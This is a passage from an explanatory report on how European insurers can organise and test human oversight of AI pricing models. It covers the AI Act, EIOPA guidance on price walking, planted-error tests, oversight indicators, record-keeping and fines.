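The table compares what the AI Act requires of overseers and their tools with what Solvency II ordinarily requires of the actuarial function. The last column lists ways an insurer could close the gap.

| Oversight task | What the actuarial function ordinarily provides | What the insurer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the pricing model and its limits | Detailed work on the models behind technical provisions, but only a general view of underwriting | A full review of the pricing model before launch and after each important change |
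| Notice problems while the model is in use | A yearly report and comparisons with past claims | Alerts and random samples that someone checks every day or week |
| Protect customers' fundamental rights | An opinion on whether premiums are high enough | Tests for groups that pay too much and for unlawful proxies, with legal advice |
| Correct one customer's premium | Nothing | Underwriters who can see the original documents and change the price |
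| Stop the model | A recommendation to the board | Written authority for a named person to pause sales or switch to the fallback tariff |

The insurer should also make sure that the actuary who approves the model did not build it. With these additions, the actuarial function could lead oversight of a life or health pricing model. Because oversight only has to be proportionate, the extra work might be modest for a simple GLM that supports a small team of underwriters, but it would be substantial for a neural network that issues thousands of quotes a day.

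By that point, though, the approval is only a small part of the oversight. An insurer that only keeps a signed approval on file will probably not comply. The Commission does not appear to have answered the AAE's request, and may leave the question to its later guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

### Who oversees motor and home pricing?

The AI Act's oversight duty does not apply to motor or home pricing, although mistakes there can also hurt people. EU law requires vehicle owners to have liability insurance, so many can't avoid a high premium by going without cover. AAE's *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) similarly warns that pricing systems outside the high-risk category can still have a significant effect on consumers.

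Existing insurance law fills part of the gap. In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on how that law applies to AI. The opinion relies mainly on Solvency II, which requires sound governance and effective internal controls, and on the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), which governs how companies design and sell insurance. It also draws on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT risks in finance. EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors and says it creates no new requirements.

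The opinion expressly excludes high-risk AI systems, so a life insurer cannot use it as evidence of compliance with Article 14, even though it has a section on human oversight. The laws behind the opinion still apply to life and health pricing. They also require proportionate controls on mathematical models that are not AI, so a motor insurer gains little by arguing that its GLM is not AI.

EIOPA expects an insurer to begin by assessing how much harm a system could do. Relevant factors include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, how far the system acts on its own and whether the insurance is compulsory. A model that sets motor premiums online would score highly on several of these. The insurer then chooses measures to match, and defines who is responsible for what:

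- The board is responsible for the overall use of AI and must know enough about the systems and their risks.
- The compliance and audit functions verify that the use of AI follows the law.
- The data protection officer verifies that the systems process personal data lawfully.
- The actuarial function is responsible for controls on AI systems within its own remit, such as those relevant to technical provisions or its underwriting opinion.

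The AAE's working group welcomed the explicit mention of actuaries. But EIOPA gives them one role among several and doesn't suggest that their approval can replace the other roles. An insurer may also appoint an AI officer or committee, or outsource some of the oversight, though it remains responsible for the result. Nobody in the roles EIOPA lists is specifically assigned to check a single customer's price, so the insurer has to cover this in its own procedures, including whom an employee should tell about a suspicious quote.

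### More oversight for models that are hard to explain

EIOPA accepts that insurers sometimes can't fully explain how an AI system reached its output. Insurers may then need to compensate with measures such as stricter limits on what the system can do and more human oversight.

Adding reviewers is an odd way to make up for a missing explanation, because a reviewer who can't see why a motor premium rose from €500 to €900 is also less able to tell whether the rise is a mistake. The extra reviewers would be in the same position as Anna, the underwriter who saw only a price and a green flag. Other forms of oversight help more, such as testing the model on known cases or comparing its prices with those of a simpler model.

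EIOPA also limits this concession to uses with no suitable alternative, and its examples are systems that process images, video or text. Motor insurers have priced with GLMs for decades, so they would struggle to claim that they have no suitable alternative to an unexplainable model. EIOPA suggests using a more explainable algorithm instead, or using the complex one only to challenge and improve a traditional model.

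### When loyalty raises the price

The IDD's product oversight and governance rules require insurers to approve each product before selling it, monitor it afterwards and make sure it doesn't harm the customers it is meant for. According to EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023), the rules also apply to prices, because the price is a characteristic of the product.

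The statement covers cases in which customers with a similar risk and cost of service pay different premiums for the same cover. It is strictest about "price walking", repeatedly raising a customer's premium at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost.

Suppose a driver pays €500 for her first year of motor insurance, made up of €350 for expected claims, €100 for expenses and €50 of margin. Her risk and the insurer's costs stay the same, but a model predicts that she is unlikely to leave. The insurer therefore raises her premium by 6% at each of the next three renewals, to about €596. Its margin on her policy has almost tripled to €146, while a new customer with the same risk still pays €500. EIOPA considers this practice unfair and in breach of the IDD, whether or not the insurer uses AI.

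An employee who reviewed any one of these renewals would probably approve it, because the facts about the driver are correct and a 6% increase is not shocking. EIOPA instead suggests comparing what long-standing and new customers with the same risk pay, or dividing the actual premium by the technical premium, which is the cost of providing the cover. This driver's technical premium is €450, and the ratio rises from 1.11 to 1.32. Insurers should also set limits on such differences. EIOPA doesn't say how high the limits should be, but a limit of 5% above the new customer's price would have blocked even the first increase, to €530.

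A person's approval does not make price walking acceptable. EIOPA wants someone sufficiently senior to approve products that use differential pricing, so that accountability is clear, but it also says that price walking suits no group of customers. If monitoring shows harm, the insurer has to stop it.

National supervisors have found that this monitoring often failed. *A fair premium for loyal policyholders* (2025), by the Dutch regulator AFM, examined car, home contents and liability insurance and found that almost half of non-life insurers earned higher margins on loyal customers. The data covered 47.7 million policies from 2021 to 2023, according to Dutch News' *"Loyalty penalty" could mean €150 extra for car insurance* (2025).

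The AFM then asked the insurers for explanations. RegAlert (2025), which summarises the regulator's December follow-up, reports that the insurers agreed the higher margins were undesirable and changed their prices or policies. The causes they gave included welcome discounts that remained in place, packages available only to new customers, and differences between old products closed to new customers and the ones that replaced them. If that account is right, some loyal customers paid more without any model singling them out. An insurer that checks only the models it uses to predict who will leave would miss these cases, so it has to compare the premiums themselves. The AFM now expects insurers to monitor margins continuously and to justify any increase after a customer's first two years.

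Some countries have gone further than EIOPA's guidance. Arthur Cox notes that Ireland introduced regulations in 2022 that deal mainly with price walking in home and motor insurance. EIOPA's statement is broader, covering every class that Solvency II lists as non-life. This includes sickness insurance, which the AI Act treats as health insurance, so a health insurer that raises renewal prices for loyal customers may have to answer under both the statement and the Act. The statement does not cover life insurance, but the IDD's general duty to treat customers fairly does.

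## How can an insurer prove that its oversight works?

An insurer has to test its reviewers to find out whether they would notice when a non-smoker is charged €480 instead of €280. It can easily show that it has assigned reviewers, trained them and given them an override button, but none of this shows that they would notice such an error. The AI Act doesn't specify how to test them.

### Checklists and experiments

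Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing oversight. An auditor using a checklist asks, for example, whether overseers know about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while somebody measures whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

A checklist takes little effort and works well for controls that are either present or absent, but it is a poor way to assess skills and attention. Anna, the underwriter who saw only a price and a green flag, could have completed a course on automation bias and still have had no way to find the error.

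An empirical test provides more direct evidence but costs more. Langer and colleagues warn that it requires expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. These problems are probably smaller for insurers than for many other companies, because underwriters do similar work every day and insurers already have files to use in the test.

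An insurer can combine the two approaches by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For example, it could use the checklist to assess its controls and an experiment to test the people who oversee pricing. It should set the pass mark before the experiment because, as Langer and colleagues point out, a company without concrete standards can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

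An insurer can also use an experiment to compare screen designs. It could give half of its underwriters Anna's screen and the other half Ben's, which shows the inputs and the medical record, and plant the same errors in both groups' files. If Ben's group finds far more of the errors, the insurer should change Anna's screen before it retrains anyone.

### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

Spain's AI supervisor recommends a similar test in its non-binding oversight guide, AESIA (2025), which predates the July 2026 amendments. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses this mode before launch and in training. In the guide's examples, the reviewer must recognise the error, mark it and enter the correct value, so an underwriter who only flagged the €480 premium as odd would not pass.

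AESIA allows planted errors only in test environments, because one in a live system could become a real error. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, is less strict. It recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't affect the public or make the reviewers' work worse.

People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so a live test is more realistic. But a fictional applicant could end up in the insurer's billing system or claims statistics. The insurer should follow the Spanish advice unless its software can reliably remove fictional files before it issues a policy.

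The guide refers to a separate spreadsheet for self-assessment questions. The spreadsheet has guiding questions for each recommended measure, according to its manual, also from AESIA (2025). The company then rates how far it has documented and implemented the measure, and the spreadsheet turns the ratings into a work plan. The ratings do not cover results, so an insurer could truthfully rate its forced-error mode "documented and implemented" even if its underwriters missed every error in a test.

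The guide is also stricter about instant quotes than the Act's wording seems to require. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and it does not favour oversight only afterwards. It accepts, however, that large volumes often make individual checks impossible. An insurer that sells life insurance online in Spain should therefore have evidence that its referral rules and samples work.

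### Planting 50 errors

Suppose an insurer hides 50 wrong premiums among 1,000 files, and its underwriters correct 40 of them. They have caught 80%, but a different set of 50 errors might have given a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, estimates the range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 67% to 89%. If the insurer had set a pass mark of 80%, this test would not show that its underwriters meet it. If they caught 160 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

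The interval accounts only for chance, not for any difference between planted errors and real ones. Planted errors are probably easier to spot, because people tend to invent errors they would recognise themselves. The insurer could reuse real errors from past complaints and samples, but these are also errors that somebody managed to find. In this test, one file in 20 contained an error. If errors are rarer in daily work, underwriters will probably miss a larger share of them, as people did in the image-search experiment.

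An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the underwriters caught all 20 wrong smoking records and 17 of 20 outdated diagnoses, but only 3 of 10 excessive profit margins. The total is still 40 out of 50, yet customers charged excessive margins have little protection.

The insurer also has to count how often underwriters change a correct premium. Suppose they did so in 19 of the other 950 files, or 2%. In the earlier example, underwriters received 400 referrals a day, and ten had the wrong premium. At the rates in this test, they would correct eight of the ten and wrongly change about eight of the other 390. The insurer would end the day with about ten wrong premiums, as many as it started with.

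Another method uses real errors. Two underwriters check the same files without seeing each other's work. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first underwriter found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors. Together they found 36, so about four remain that neither found. This assumes that the errors one underwriter misses are unrelated to those the other misses. If both overlook the same difficult cases, the true total is higher than estimated and their catch rates are lower.

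The insurer could also test whether it would notice a fault in the model itself, which these file tests don't show. It could raise the predicted deaths in one region by 10% in a test copy of its data, then measure how long its actuaries take to find the change.

### Reading the indicators together

Between tests, insurers can track indicators from daily work. The EDPS checklist suggests error detection rate, override frequency, reaction time and how often reviewers agree with each other.

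Each of these can mislead on its own. A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that underwriters approve everything, and a high rate may mean that they are careful or that they change prices arbitrarily. The table gives invented results for four underwriters who each reviewed 400 real cases and 20 planted errors. A second reviewer checked the changes to the real cases without knowing who had made them.

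| Underwriter | Real premiums changed | Changes confirmed as correct | Typical time per case | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 minute | 4 of 20 |
| Ben | 12 | 11 of 12 | 15 minutes | 17 of 20 |
| Carla | 48 | 12 of 48 | 14 minutes | 16 of 20 |
| David | 2 | 2 of 2 | 12 minutes | 17 of 20 |

Anna and David have the same override rate, and all their changes were correct. But David catches most planted errors, so he probably changes few real premiums because few are wrong. He may handle a simpler product, for example. Anna misses most of the planted errors, which her override accuracy doesn't show because it covers only the premiums she changed.

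Carla spends about as long on each case as Ben and catches almost as many planted errors. But three-quarters of her changes replaced a correct premium with a wrong one. She may need clearer guidance on when to override the model.

The comparison is fair only if the underwriters receive similar cases, ideally assigned at random. Anna's screen or workload may also explain her results. The EDPS checklist calls for looking for the root cause of a failure, not a scapegoat.

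Some cases have no clearly correct premium, such as an applicant with an old back injury. The insurer can give the same file to several underwriters and compare their prices. If they range from €300 to €420, the premium depends heavily on who reviews the case. Close agreement shows that the underwriters are consistent, but not that their price is right or fair.

Even when overrides are correct, a high rate of them may mean the system is faulty. The EDPS checklist advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. If Ben kept finding the same wrong smoking code, the insurer should fix the software instead of relying on him to catch the error. It should also not set a target for overrides, because underwriters could meet it by making needless changes.

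### Records that let an outsider check a premium

An outsider can judge a review only if the insurer has kept the evidence. For the premium that Ben corrected from €480 to €280, the records should include:

- the original application and medical record, with the dates on which the insurer received them;
- the data that reached the pricing model, including the wrong smoking code;
- the versions of the model, underwriting rules and commercial adjustments in use at the time;
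- the system's price, divided into expected claims, expenses and margin;
- the reason the case reached Ben, such as a referral rule or a complaint;
- what his screen showed, when he opened and closed the case, and why he changed the price;
- the premium the customer finally paid, and any refund.

The insurer can test these records by asking someone outside the team to reproduce both prices. The attempt will usually fail if the insurer has kept only the latest version of its model.

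The AI Act requires some of these records, but probably not all. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks, identify substantial modifications and monitor its operation. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework - Part 1: Logging* (2026), a draft companion to the oversight standard, covers this logging, but its table of contents mentions the people involved in a review only under remote biometric identification. An automatic log could therefore contain the €480 quote but not Ben's name or reasons. The Spanish guide recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did.

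Under Article 26(6), the insurer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, financial institutions must keep these logs with their other regulatory records. Six months is too short for most premiums, since a customer may not notice an overcharge until the policy renews a year later. But data protection law does not let an insurer keep health data indefinitely in case it is needed later, so the insurer should set separate periods for customers and for applicants who never bought a policy.

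The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system's launch. The documentation helps explain how the model worked, but not what happened to an individual customer.

### Who checks the evidence?

No outside body has to approve a life or health pricing system before launch. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently matter only for biometric systems, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendment. Under Article 43, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its system and documents against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system.

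An insurer that builds its own model certifies its own oversight design. The assessment covers whether people can oversee the system, not whether the insurer's underwriters do it well. The first outsider to examine how well they do it may be a supervisor investigating a complaint. If the supervisor makes a request and gives reasons for it, the insurer, as the system's provider, must show that the system complies and hand over the logs it controls.

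For insurers, this supervisor is normally the authority that already oversees their finances. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, this rule applies when the AI system's use is directly connected to the financial service, as pricing is. Member states may choose a different authority. The Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that financial supervisors can build these checks into their existing supervision.

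Ireland designated its Central Bank in 2025, but other countries have been slower, so an insurer that operates in several countries should check which authority each has named.

The 2026 amendment left this arrangement largely intact. It made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes an exception for financial institutions' systems under Article 74(6). If an AI company sold an insurer a pricing system built on the company's own model, the AI Office could supervise the company, while the insurer would still answer to its national authority.

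Under the amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights also now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. A financial supervisor could therefore request an insurer's review records on behalf of an equality body investigating the use of postcodes in pricing.

### What can poor oversight cost?

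Under Article 99, providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such breaches include a provider's failure to design a system for oversight and a deployer's failure to assign competent people to oversee it. For an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

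For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but did not change the basic amounts. A small mid-cap insurer with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million for poor oversight, instead of €15 million.

Authorities must consider how serious a breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the company did to limit the harm. Test results can therefore help or hurt an insurer. Suppose its underwriters caught only four of 20 planted errors. The records would support its defence if it then gave them a better screen, but would show that it knew about the problem if it changed nothing. Some insurers may be tempted not to test, but they would then have little evidence when a supervisor asks whether their oversight is effective.
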